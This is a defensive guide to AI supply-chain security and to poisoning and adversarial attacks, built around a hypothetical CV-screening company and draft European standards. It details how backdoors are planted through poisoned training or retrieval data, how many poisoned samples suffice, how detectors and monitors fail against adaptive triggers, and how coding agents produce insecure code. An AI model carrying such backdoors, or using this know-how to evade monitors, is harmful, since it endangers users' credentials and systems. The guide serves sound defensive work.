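EN 40000-1-2 covers products with digital elements in general. The October 2025 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements* (2025), sets out the principles of a risk-based approach, security by design, security by default and transparency. It also covers activities from planning to decommissioning, including secure implementation, distribution and managing third-party components. Most activities have separate headings for inputs, requirements, outputs and assessment criteria, which should make it easier for a company to show an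 auditor what it did. An annex gives an example security agreement with a supplier. The published standard may differ from this draft.

The European Commission presented the November 2026 publication as a practical tool for manufacturers. However, IBF Solutions' *Current status of standardisation for the Cyber Resilience Act* reported on 16 November that there were no plans to cite EN 40000-1-2 in the Official Journal. Unless that changes, following the standard will give no presumption of conformity, even under the Cyber Resilience Act. A companion standard, EN 40000-1-4, is to supply the technical controls. The original deadline for such standards was 30 October 2027, six weeks before most of the act's obligations begin, but the Commission has since extended some of the deadlines by three months.

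| Document | Legal status | Scope | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 304 223 | Voluntary European standard; the Estonian catalogue links it to no EU law | AI models and systems, from design to disposal | Duties by role, including rules on hashes, data sources and training environments |
| NIST SSDF 1.1 with SP 800-218A | Voluntary US guidance | All software, with a profile for developing AI models | Practices that fit into an existing development process |
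| EN 40000-1-2 | Voluntary European standard; no planned citation, according to IBF Solutions | Products with digital elements | Risk management and activities with assessment criteria |
| Annex B of prEN 18282 | Advice in a draft | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Three recommendations on organisation |

The company needs one development process rather than four. It could use EN 304 223 as its checklist, because the text is free and specific to AI, and add missing software practices from NIST. EN 40000-1-2 becomes more important if the Cyber Resilience Act applies to the product. The UK Government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* offers example solutions but allows others.

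### Recording where data and models come from

The first step in protecting the supply chain is to keep provenance records, which show where each dataset and model came from and what happened to it afterwards. The main reason, according to ETSI, is that developers are likely to discover poisoned data only after training, if at all.

Suppose an employer reports in March that forty applicants from the previous summer were fake. The company needs to find and remove their records and identify every classifier trained on them. It can do this only if each training record includes the upload date, the account that submitted the CV and the person who set the label, and if the company keeps a list of the records used to train each classifier. Without such a list, it might have to retrain every recent version as a precaution.

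The company should record the base model's publisher, repository, exact revision and download date. The model's name isn't enough, because the publisher can later put different files under the same name. The build should request a fixed revision, so that the product changes to a new one only when someone decides to adopt it.

ETSI also requires developers and operators to rerun evaluations on any released model they intend to use. Even if the publisher reports its own test results honestly, the company could learn little from them about how the model handles CVs.

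The language model needs different treatment because the company never receives its files. The company can ask the supplier for a fixed version and for notice of changes. It can also run the same few hundred test CVs through the model every week, since a sudden shift in the summaries would suggest that the supplier has changed something.

### What a hash or signature proves

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single character of the file produces a completely different hash. If the company stores the hash of the base model it tested and compares it with the file's current hash each time the training server loads the model, it will notice any later change to the file. ETSI requires developers to publish hashes for model components they make available to others.

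A hash on the download page gives much weaker protection against an intruder, because anyone who can replace the model there can probably replace the hash too.

A digital signature deals with this problem. The publisher signs the file's hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An intruder who controls the download page but not the private key cannot produce a valid signature for a different file. The company must get the public key, or the identity linked to it, from somewhere other than the download page.

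A valid signature proves that someone with access to the private key signed exactly these bytes. It does not prove any of the following:

- The model is safe. A publisher can sign a model without knowing that it contains a backdoor.
- The signer is honest, or is the person the company thinks it is dealing with.
- The key is still under the publisher's control.
- The file is current. An intruder could put back an old version with a known fault, and its signature would still be valid.

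A signature should cover every file that affects the model's behaviour, including the configuration and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Otherwise someone could change how the model reads its input without touching the signed weights. For training data, the company can sign a dated snapshot before each annual fine-tuning. If a signature check fails, the loading program must stop rather than just show a warning, because developers soon learn to ignore warnings.

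An attack on LiteLLM shows the limits of these checks. LiteLLM is an open-source library that gives programs one interface to many suppliers' language models, so the recruitment company's orchestrator might well use it. In March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions to PyPI, the main public repository for Python packages. The malware collected passwords and access keys, and one version ran whenever Python started, even in programs that did not use the library. LiteLLM's maintainers believed that the attackers had obtained publishing credentials through Trivy, a security scanner in the project's build process that had itself been compromised.

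The repository accepted the uploads because the credentials were valid, and it calculated correct hashes for the malicious files. If a company had installed the newest version that day, the files would have passed the hash check and the malware would have run. A company that kept to a specific older version and checked it against a stored hash would have been safe. Waiting a few days before adopting routine updates also helps against such attacks, though urgent security fixes need to be adopted faster.

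### File formats that can run code

Some model file formats can contain programs as well as numbers. Python's pickle format, long common for machine learning models, stores instructions for rebuilding objects. These instructions can call almost any function on the computer, so opening a malicious pickle file can be as dangerous as running an unknown program.

CEN-CENELEC define a model deserialization attack as one in which malicious code runs when a program loads or executes a model. Their examples include embedded scripts and custom layers.

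In February 2025, the software security firm ReversingLabs reported finding two models on the model repository Hugging Face that contained code that would give an attacker remote control of the user's computer. The files used an unusual form of compression, and each pickle was deliberately broken after the malicious instructions. Python carries out pickle instructions in order, so it would run the malicious part before reaching the error. Hugging Face's scanning tool did not flag the files as unsafe. ReversingLabs thought the models looked more like a test of the technique than an active campaign. Hugging Face removed them.

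The case suggests that scanning is a poor substitute for a safer format. The safetensors format holds only the numbers and a description of their layout, so an ordinary loader has no instructions to carry out. If the base model is available only as a pickle file, the company can convert it to safetensors on an isolated machine with no stored passwords or network access, then delete that machine.

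A download that uses safetensors can still be unsafe, because some repositories also supply Python files that define how the model works, and a loading option can allow them to run. The company should keep this option off, or review and store those files like any other source code. A safe format also has no effect on what the model has learned.

### Bills of materials for AI

A bill of materials for an AI system lists its models, datasets, software components and possibly prompts, along with the links between them. CycloneDX and SPDX, two common formats for such lists, both have fields for models and datasets.

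The recruitment company's entry for its classifier might include the version and hash, the base model and its revision, the training snapshot, the fine-tuning code, the software libraries and the evaluation results. When news of the LiteLLM attack broke, a company with such lists could have searched them for the two affected versions in minutes instead of having to inspect every server.

The company may lack the information to complete its bill of materials. The publisher of the base model may not disclose its training data, and the supplier of the language model will probably disclose even less. The company should enter "unknown" in the fields it can't fill instead of leaving them out, so that a reviewer can see what the company has accepted on trust.

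ETSI requires an operator that chooses a poorly documented or poorly secured model to justify the decision in writing, assess the risks and have measures to reduce them. The operator must also share the documentation with end users. This could discourage a company from choosing a model only because it scored slightly better on a public test.

### Training environments and repeatable builds

ETSI requires dedicated environments for development and model tuning, with technical separation and only the access rights that the work needs. The recruitment company's training server needs the approved training snapshot, the base model and somewhere to write the result, but not the e-mail tool's credentials or open internet access. Without these, a malicious library running on the server could steal less and would have no easy way to send it out.

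The training job also shouldn't be able to deploy the classifier it produces. It can write the new classifier to a holding area, where a separate program checks the hash, runs the evaluation and waits for a second person's approval. An intruder on the training server could still corrupt the new classifier, but could not change the live one directly.

The same two-person rule should apply to training scripts, data filters and system prompts. One changed line in a filter could admit thousands of unchecked CVs, and a reviewer who looks only at the web application's code would miss the change.

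A reproducible build of ordinary software gives identical files to anyone who starts from the same source code. If a published program differs from an independent rebuild, someone may have tampered with the build machine. Models are harder to reproduce because training uses random choices and often runs many calculations in parallel, which can change the order of additions and therefore the result. In a common number format, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0 because the computer rounds away the 1, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. Over millions of training steps, such rounding differences can produce different weights.

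The company can still record the code, data snapshot, library versions, settings and random seed (the number that fixes the random choices). It can then use these to train again and compare the two classifiers on the same test CVs. If their scores differ by no more than two points on 99% of the CVs, that is good evidence that the records are complete. But a backdoor that responds to one rare phrase could easily affect only CVs in the remaining 1%, or might not be triggered in the test at all. If the backdoor came from the base model or the training snapshot, both classifiers would probably have it.

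### Code written by AI agents

AI agents can write much of the software around a model, and their code enters the product through the same build process. Published evidence supports reviewing this code carefully, although the tested models are now several generations old.

In July 2025 Veracode, a company that sells code-scanning tools, reported a test of more than 100 language models on 80 programming tasks. The models' code contained a security flaw in 45% of cases. Veracode chose tasks in which a known type of flaw could occur, so the figure does not measure how often flaws occur in ordinary code.

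*Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, a December 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues, tested AI coding on 200 feature requests from open-source projects. An agent based on Claude 4 Sonnet produced working code for 61% of them, but only 10.5% of its solutions were both working and secure. The agent compares less badly with human programmers than it might appear, because the researchers chose features that people had originally implemented with a vulnerability. The gap between the two figures is more informative, because it shows that tests of whether a feature works will miss many security faults.

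This could easily happen in the recruitment system. Suppose a developer asks an agent to make searches faster, and the agent queries the retrieval store directly, skipping the filter that separates employers. Every existing test still passes, because each one checks only that recruiters can find their own applicants. A reviewer has to notice that no test checks whether a recruiter can find another employer's applicants.

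Agents can also invent dependencies. In a 2025 study, Spracklen and colleagues examined 576,000 code samples from 16 models. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages that commercial models recommended did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. An attacker can register one of the invented names and wait for someone to install it. The company can block this by restricting builds to packages on an approved list and requiring a person to approve additions.

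A case from early 2026 shows what can happen when nobody reviews the code. Moltbook was a social network for AI agents, and its founder said publicly that he had not written any of its code. The security firm Wiz found that its database had no working access rules. Outsiders could change posts and read roughly 1.5 million access tokens and 35,000 e-mail addresses. One case can't show how often this happens, and human developers have left many databases open too. But a basic check of who could read the database would have found the fault.

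For its own agents, the recruitment company could set these rules:

- An agent works under its own account, so the records show which changes it made.
- It can propose changes but cannot approve them, publish a release or alter the build process.
- A person who did not give the agent the task reviews each change and must be able to explain it.
- Changes to the employer filter, the e-mail tool, the signature checks or the training filters need a named senior reviewer.
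- Someone other than the agent specifies the security tests, because an agent that misunderstood the task may write tests with the same mistake.

A coding agent can produce more code in a day than a person can review properly. Automated scanners help find familiar flaws, and reviewers can spend less time on a change to a button's colour than on a change to access rights. If they still can't keep up, the company has to merge less code, because approving unread changes would create a record of human review without protecting against flaws.

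### Are most real breaches conventional?

A sceptic could object that attackers mostly use stolen passwords, malicious packages and open databases. If so, prEN 18282 would cover the attacks that researchers write about and leave out the ones that companies suffer. The three incidents give this objection considerable support.

| Incident | Way in | Likely position under prEN 18282 (inferred) |
|---|---|---|
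| LiteLLM, 2026 | Stolen publishing credentials | Outside, as conventional cybersecurity |
| Hugging Face models, 2025 | Code hidden in model files | Probably inside, because the draft defines this attack |
| Moltbook, 2026 | Database without working access rules | Mostly outside |

None of the attackers or researchers needed to fool a model. Even the Hugging Face case relied on a weakness software developers had long known about, although the malicious code arrived in a model file.

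Three chosen examples can't show what share of all breaches is conventional, though, and a count of known incidents would probably be biased towards conventional ones. An open database leaves clear evidence, and a researcher can find the database from outside the company. If someone poisoned the recruitment classifier, the only sign might be a few odd scores, which the company would take for ordinary errors.

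Attackers can also use conventional security weaknesses to cause damage specific to AI. Anyone who could change Moltbook's posts could have planted instructions for the agents that read them. In the recruitment system, an intruder with a stolen password could alter the training data or the system prompt. Better password security would make this less likely, but the company would also need AI-specific measures to detect the change and limit its effects.

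The objection is therefore a strong argument against relying on prEN 18282 alone. The recruitment company should pin package versions, restrict credentials and configure its database properly before adding elaborate defences against rare attacks on the classifier. These basic measures are usually cheaper, and they also protect the data and weights that the AI-specific measures are meant to defend.

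## Poisoned data and poisoned models

The first measures in clause 10 of prEN 18282 address data poisoning (clause 10.1) and model poisoning (clause 10.2), in two to three pages each. Only the headings are public, and each clause has five, one for each of the draft's goals. The last heading in clause 10.2 is "Control - Impact limitation", which may mean that CEN-CENELEC expect some poisoned models to get past the other defences.

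Fake applications and a tampered base model can leave the recruitment classifier with the same hidden rule, so many of the defences overlap.

### How poisoning works

During training, each labelled CV shifts the classifier's weights slightly towards predicting that label. An attacker who adds thousands of junk records can make the classifier less accurate overall. The company would probably notice, because the classifier would also do badly on the CVs set aside for testing.

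A backdoor is harder to notice. A classifier that has learned to give higher scores to anyone whose input contains a rare phrase still scores everyone else as before, so ordinary tests don't reveal the backdoor. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that their largest backdoored models averaged 58.5% on tests of general ability, compared with 58.3% for a clean model.

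The trigger can be something other than a phrase. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built backdoors that respond to a style of writing or to any mention of a particular person. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) describes earlier work in which fine-tuning itself is the trigger. A base model with such a backdoor could pass every check when the company downloads it, then change its behaviour once the company trains it on CVs.

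The recruitment company trains its classifier on rejected applications as well as successful ones, so an attacker can easily make it penalise a phrase by submitting weak CVs that contain the phrase. Making it favour a phrase is harder, because the CVs have to be good enough to earn interviews. For example, an attacker could upload several hundred hopeless CVs that all name the same college. Recruiters would rightly reject them, and next year's classifier might mark down every real graduate of that college.

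### The 250-document study

Describing the size of a poisoning attack as a share of the training data, as researchers used to do, can be misleading. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025), a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, showed this in October 2025. The team trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each model was normally trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest got more than 20 times as much text as the smallest.

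The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. For the two smaller models, they also tried half and double the usual amount of clean text. They ran every set-up three times, which produced 72 models.

Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then 400 to 900 random tokens. These documents were meant to make the model write gibberish whenever it saw the trigger. To test this, the researchers gave each model 300 passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of its output, a measure of how hard text is to predict. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

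The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on all four sizes of model, raising perplexity by more than 200. The largest model was about as easy to poison as the smallest, even though it was trained on more clean text.

Producing gibberish is a simple and fairly harmless behaviour, and Anthropic cautions that the study's pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. The researchers also did not show that the backdoor would survive the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. When they simulated such training on models with a different backdoor, which made them switch from English to German, that backdoor lost most of its effect.

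Anthropic adds that an attacker's main difficulty is getting documents into the training data, rather than writing enough of them. This is reassuring for a company that chooses its training data carefully, but much less so for the recruitment company, which trains on documents it invites strangers to upload.

### Why a percentage is a poor limit

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens and the smallest on 12 billion:

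- 420,000 ÷ 260 billion = 0.00016%
- 420,000 ÷ 12 billion = 0.0035%

A percentage limit on contamination allows more poisoned documents as the dataset grows, even though an attacker doesn't need more. Under a limit of 0.001%, for example, the small model's data would exceed the limit and the large model's would not, although both models have a working backdoor. An attacker could put about 1,550 poisoned documents into the large model's data without exceeding the limit, six times as many as the attack needed.

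If the recruitment company had 500,000 labelled CVs, a limit of 0.1% would allow 500 fake ones. The company would do better to limit how many records any one outsider can contribute, and to test how many fakes it takes to plant a backdoor in its own classifier. The headings of clause 10.1 do not show whether the draft sets a limit, or what kind.

### Newer results on fine-tuning and agents

The recruitment company fine-tunes an existing model, and the number of poisoned examples seems to matter most in fine-tuning too. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German when the prompt contained a trigger. They needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples for the attack to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

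That number varies with the training settings and the task, however. With faster learning settings, 20 examples were enough. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) needed far more for a harder task. They taught an agent to upload the user's passwords and keys, without mentioning it, once the system date reached 2026. In 161 training runs on one model, the backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up almost half of the data. It became common from about 1,000. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the agent often misbehaved without the trigger too, which makes such a backdoor easier to catch.

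Hu and colleagues tested whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training could survive the later stages. They trained models on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poisoned, and then used clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was designed to make the agent download and run an attacker's program. In one version, the trigger was any file path containing a certain company's name, which could easily appear in the victim's own request.

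The largest of these models, with 4 billion parameters, ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the prompts with such a path. The smallest model did so on only 13.1%, so larger models were more vulnerable in this experiment. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, the largest model's rate fell to 10.5%.

| Study | Hidden behaviour | Poisoned examples | Share of training data | Result |
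|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, from scratch | Write gibberish | 250 | 0.00016% to 0.0035% | Worked at all four sizes |
| Souly and colleagues, fine-tuning | Answer in German | 50 to 90 | 5% to 9% of 1,000; 0.05% to 0.09% of 100,000 | Over 80% success |
| Pallakonda and colleagues, fine-tuning | Upload passwords and keys | About 1,000 | 24% to 56% | Often took hold |
| Hu and colleagues, from scratch, file-path trigger | Run an attacker's program | 500,000 | 0.1% | 92.7% of prompts |
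| Hu and colleagues, from scratch, rare-string trigger | Run an attacker's program | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% of prompts, in a single run |

The results of Hu and colleagues weaken the hope that later clean training will remove earlier poisoning. But half a million documents is a large campaign, so the results do not mean that 250 web pages could take over an agent. None of these experiments used a classifier that scores CVs, so the recruitment company cannot take a safe number from the table.

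### Poisoning the store of past applications

CEN-CENELEC's definition of data poisoning also covers retrieval, so the recruitment company should assume that the five goals in clause 10.1 apply to its store of past applications, even if it never trains a model on them.

Poisoned retrieval data takes effect without any training. Suppose someone submits an application in a rival candidate's name that falsely says the rival was fired from past jobs. When a recruiter searches for that candidate, the language model may include the false dismissals in its summary. The application contains no hidden instructions, so a filter for prompt injection would not detect it. One fake among a million documents can be enough, because the model reads only the few that the search returns, so a percentage limit is useless here.

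Hu and colleagues note that other researchers have implanted backdoors through an agent's memory or retrieval store. They consider such attacks less accessible to outsiders, because ordinary web users cannot usually reach those parts of a system. The recruitment portal, however, gives outsiders that access.

A poisoned store is easier to clean than a poisoned model. The company can delete the fake application, its embedding and any saved summaries that used it. It must also delete the copy in the training data, or the same document could poison a model trained on that data next year.

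### Prevent: control what enters training

The cheapest defence is to stop using every upload as training data. The company could train only on applications from people whose identity an employer has confirmed, which usually happens at the interview. This would exclude most fake applicants with excellent CVs, because they are unlikely to attend an interview.

It does not work for rejected applicants, because nobody meets them. The company can't leave them out, because the classifier needs examples of unsuccessful CVs. It could use a limited sample of these CVs, spread evenly across employers, with a cap on records from any one account, address or device. This would make the training set smaller and might make the scores less accurate. An attacker with hundreds of convincing accounts could still get some fake CVs into the training set.

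A filter that removes most poisoned records can still leave enough to plant a backdoor. Suppose 50 fakes are enough and an attacker uploads 1,000. A filter that catches 90% leaves 100, twice as many as needed. To stop the attack, it would have to catch more than 95%, or more than 97.5% if the attacker uploaded 2,000. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters need near-perfect recall. Their most effective poison was also hard to recognise, because it stated the hidden rule in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software change. With the file-path trigger, it succeeded on 92.7% of prompts, compared with 3.2% for poison written as sample conversations.

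For the base model, prevention mostly means choosing the publisher carefully. Provenance records and signatures offer no protection if the publisher planted the backdoor, as in the attack that Pallakonda and colleagues studied. Good benchmark scores don't rule out a backdoor either, since their larger poisoned models scored about the same as the original on average across 18 benchmarks.

### Detect: search the data and the model

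The natural first step is to search the data for phrases that appear in very few CVs but almost always go with the same decision. A program can list these phrases, and a person can then look at the CVs together. This method suits crude attacks that use a fixed phrase, but it will also flag many innocent patterns, such as the name of a small college whose graduates happen to do well.

Checking CVs at random is a poor substitute. If 250 of 500,000 CVs are fake, a reviewer who reads 2,000 has about a 63% chance of seeing at least one fake. At a minute per CV, reading them takes about 33 hours. A reviewer who does find fakes will most likely see only one or two, with nothing to show that they belong to a group.

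The company can also search the classifier itself for trigger words, by adding words one at a time to a set of test CVs and looking for any that move the scores far more than they should. Hughes and colleagues tried a similar method on language models, testing about 24,000 tokens, plus the real trigger, on roughly 150 prompts each. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases, in the top three in 17, and 345th in one. In some of the cases where it did not rank first, the model had barely learned the backdoor, or many random words caused the same bad behaviour as the trigger.

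Such a search takes about 3.6 million runs of the model. With a small classifier that needs a hundredth of a second per CV, that takes ten hours, which is practical once a year. But the researchers had made sure that the trigger was on their list. A real attacker could use a four-word phrase or a writing style as the trigger, and a search through single words might miss it.

Microsoft (2026) developed a scanner that does not need such a list. Backdoored language models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples, so the scanner gets a model to repeat fragments of them, then tests which fragments change its behaviour as a trigger would. It does not need the exact trigger, because part of one is often enough to set off the backdoor. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors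 and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, though, a scanner that wrongly flagged one in ten would still have about a one in four chance of raising no false alarms.

Microsoft's scanner needs the model's files, so the recruitment company cannot use it on the language model that its supplier hosts. The company could scan the base model if it is a GPT-like language model, and should do so before and after fine-tuning in case fine-tuning triggers a backdoor. Microsoft recommends the scanner only as part of a wider defence, and says that it works best when the trigger always produces the same response.

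Other studies show how detection fails on less convenient backdoors:

- The trigger may be a topic. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's basic assumption on a model whose backdoor responded to an obsession with Harry Potter. Only 1 of 512 freely generated texts had anything to do with it.
- There may be no trigger. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) points out that searching for triggers cannot work on a model whose poisoned behaviour does not depend on one.
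- The attacker may know the defence. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) presents a method that found part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors just by analysing the weights. Against an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the defence, it found 0 of 16.
- The trigger may be an ordinary word. *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026) tested scanners that check each input. One designed to spot gibberish caught 70% of triggers made from lookalike letters, but only 4% to 6% of those made by inserting words.

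*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports more encouraging results from tests of methods that look for unusual activity inside a model as it processes an input. Two existing methods did little better than chance on a complex trigger, while the study's new method was almost perfect. The company could reasonably try such tools, but it should keep its other defences even if they find nothing. Many detection methods are also demanding to run, because they require repeated fine-tuning or an exhaustive search for triggers (*BackFlush*, 2026).

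### Respond: quarantine

Once the company suspects poisoning, it should stop the next training run and set the suspect records aside. It should keep them for now, because investigators can use them to find related fakes, but hide them from the retrieval store so that no recruiter sees them.

The harder decision is whether to switch off the classifier. If 10,000 people have applied and recruiters need two minutes for each CV, reading them all would take about 333 hours. A manager facing that workload will be tempted to wait for more evidence while the classifier goes on rejecting people. Keeping an earlier version ready to run makes the decision much easier. Quarantining the base model, however, means blocking every classifier built on it, including earlier versions.

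Quarantine works only as well as the company can identify what to isolate, and it has no success rate like a scanner's. It does nothing for candidates the classifier has already scored, so the company should list them and have recruiters reassess them.

### Resolve: roll back or retrain

Rolling back to last year's classifier takes minutes if the company has kept it. The old version will have been trained on fewer recent jobs, and it may contain the same backdoor if the attack began earlier than anyone realised. The company should find the earliest fake record and return to a classifier trained before that record entered the data.

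The lasting remedy is to remove the fakes and train again from a clean base model. Continuing to train the poisoned classifier on clean CVs is less reliable. In one of the fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues, a backdoor almost vanished after 100,000 clean examples, but in the experiments by Hu and colleagues, a backdoor survived all of the clean training. Fine-tuning a small classifier again also takes far less computing power than building a large language model. If the backdoor came from the base model, though, the company needs a different base model.

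Knowing the trigger makes repair much more effective. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that write by filling in hidden words. After identifying the trigger, the researchers retrained the models to ignore it, which cut the attack's average success rate from 95% to 1% with little loss of ability. That result may not carry over to a CV classifier, but the company can at least add the known trigger to its test CVs and check that the scores no longer change.

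Some researchers have tried to remove backdoors by pruning, which means deleting parts of the model. Hughes and colleagues removed half of certain components from models that had learned to answer harmful requests. The attack's success rate fell from about 21% to between 7% and 10%, but the models' scores on a general knowledge test also fell by about a quarter. When they tested a backdoor that made models write negatively, removing 90% of the model made the attack more successful and reduced general knowledge scores to the level of guessing. Retraining is the better choice for anyone who has the data.

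### Control: limit what a backdoor can do

A company can limit the damage from backdoors even if it cannot be sure of finding them all. Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's actions before they happen, because a backdoored agent must eventually issue a harmful command, whatever the trigger was.

Pallakonda and colleagues measured one such check. A small, fast model screens each action, and a larger one evaluates the most dangerous-looking actions using the conversation. The monitor caught every malicious action, wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones and added an average delay of about half a second. All the malicious actions were the same upload command, so the result is only weak evidence that the monitor would catch other attacks. At 2,000 legitimate e-mails a day, a similar error rate would produce about 35 false alarms for somebody to review. This check suits the e-mail tool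 and works even though the company cannot inspect its supplier's model.

The classifier only outputs a score, so it takes no actions that a monitor could block. One option is to divide the training CVs at random into five parts, train a classifier on each and use the middle of the five scores. If the number of fakes needed to poison one classifier stays roughly constant, an attacker would need about five times as many to control the result. Each classifier would learn from less data and probably be less accurate, and scoring would take five times as much computation. The method also gives no protection if all five classifiers start from the same poisoned base model.

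The company could also score live applications with both the new classifier and the previous one each time it updates the model, and send a CV to a recruiter without a score if the two results differ by more than, say, 20 points. Graduates of the college in the earlier example would then reach a person instead of dropping to the bottom of the list. This works only if the older classifier is clean and recruiters read the CVs they receive.

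## Inputs crafted to make a classifier err

An attacker can fool a classifier by crafting its input, without tampering with the training data. Clause 10.3 of prEN 18282, "Adversarial attacks or model evasion", covers these attacks in a little over two pages. Its public headings include the usual five goals, but it is the only one of the five attack clauses that starts with a "General" heading. CEN-CENELEC may have added the "General" heading to explain how the two terms in the title relate, because their definitions differ in an important way.

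### How small is a small change?

Researchers usually define an adversarial example mathematically. Take an input x with the correct label y, a model f, and a loss L, which measures how wrong the model's answer is. The attacker looks for the change δ that solves this problem:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y), with the size of δ at most ε

The limit ε keeps the change small. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, researchers often use 8/255, so no pixel value may change by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

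An attacker who has the model's weights can find an effective perturbation δ in a few steps. A program computes whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the loss, moves every pixel slightly in that direction, trims any change beyond the limit, and repeats.

CEN-CENELEC also require an adversarial example to include "a small perturbation compared to a typical or expected input", but the definition gives no limit or unit. Many realistic attacks use perturbations that are not small in the mathematical sense. A sticker on a road sign leaves most of the image unchanged but completely changes the pixels it covers. A candidate who rewrites a CV may change nearly every word without changing any facts.

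The draft's separate definition of model evasion probably covers both. It describes an attack that can "alter correct behaviour of an AI system on specific input". This wording is broad enough to include prompt injection and sets no limit on the size of the perturbation. The draft's scope follows the AI Act's wording on inputs crafted to cause errors and sets no size limit either. A provider that tested only small perturbations would therefore be reading the clause narrowly.

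A definition of evasion that doesn't limit the size of the change needs another boundary, or every well-written CV would count as an attack. The recruitment company could treat a change as evasion if it moves the score but would not change the opinion of a careful recruiter who read both versions. Invented work experience falls outside this rule because it would fool the recruiter too, and reference checks are a more suitable defence against it than a better classifier.

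### Adversarial training

The most widely studied defence is to attack the model during training and teach it the right answers. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write the objective in its standard form, where θ stands for the model's weights:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximise over δ the loss L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

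The inner part finds the most damaging permitted change to each training example. The outer part adjusts the weights so that the model performs as well as possible on the changed examples.

With the usual ten attack steps per example, a round of adversarial training takes about nine times as much computation as a normal round. Robust models also need more data. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best model on 300 million synthetic images, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images.

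The model also becomes less accurate on ordinary inputs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured this loss for all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests models with a standard set of four attacks. The table shows the most robust model for each of three image collections.

| Images and limit per pixel | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Best ordinary model, without attack |
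|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

Some of the gap between the robust and ordinary models comes from differences in design. When Bunzel compared models of the same or similar design, the average loss was between 3.5 and 17.5 percentage points, depending on the test.

The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so these figures may understate what is now possible. For models that handle both images and text, *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports a robustness gain of about 20% on ImageNet over the previous best. The method uses adversarial training from the start, on data from across the web, instead of adding it at the end.

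Larger models and more data will probably not solve the problem by themselves. Bartoldson and colleagues projected that robustness on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90%, and that even matching human performance would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 advanced chips. These projections assume 2024 training methods, and better algorithms could change them. In a small study, the researchers also found that people misclassified about 10% of the attacked images because the attack had changed what the picture seemed to show, so some of the apparent failures come from a flawed test.

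Adversarial training does not guarantee robustness. A classifier that withstands one attack may still fail against a stronger one, as many defences that looked sound later did.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing does give a guarantee. A program makes many copies of the input, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that this answer cannot change as long as the total change to the input is smaller than a certain radius. In its common form, the radius is:

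R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and p is the probability that a noisy copy gets the top answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. If σ is 0.5 and p is 0.99, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, so R is about 1.16.

The proof relies on the overlap between the clouds of noisy copies before and after the input changes. After a small shift the two clouds still largely coincide, so most copies must still get the same answer. In the worst case, a shift of distance d lowers the probability of the top answer to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). In the example, a shift of 1.0 leaves it at about 63%, still a majority. At 1.16 it reaches 50%, and the guarantee no longer holds.

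Distance here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with pixel values on a scale of 0 to 1. With a radius of 1.16, the guarantee holds if an attacker changes 100 pixel values by about 30 out of 255 each, or 1,000 values by about 9 each. A sticker that changes 2,500 values by 100 each creates a distance of almost 20, which is far outside the guarantee.

The program has to estimate p by sampling. Even if every copy gets the same answer, the program needs 688 copies to show with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 0.99. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image, which took 110 seconds for each ImageNet image on a graphics card of the time. Their classifier gave a correct and guaranteed answer for 49% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5 and for 37% at a radius of 1.0.

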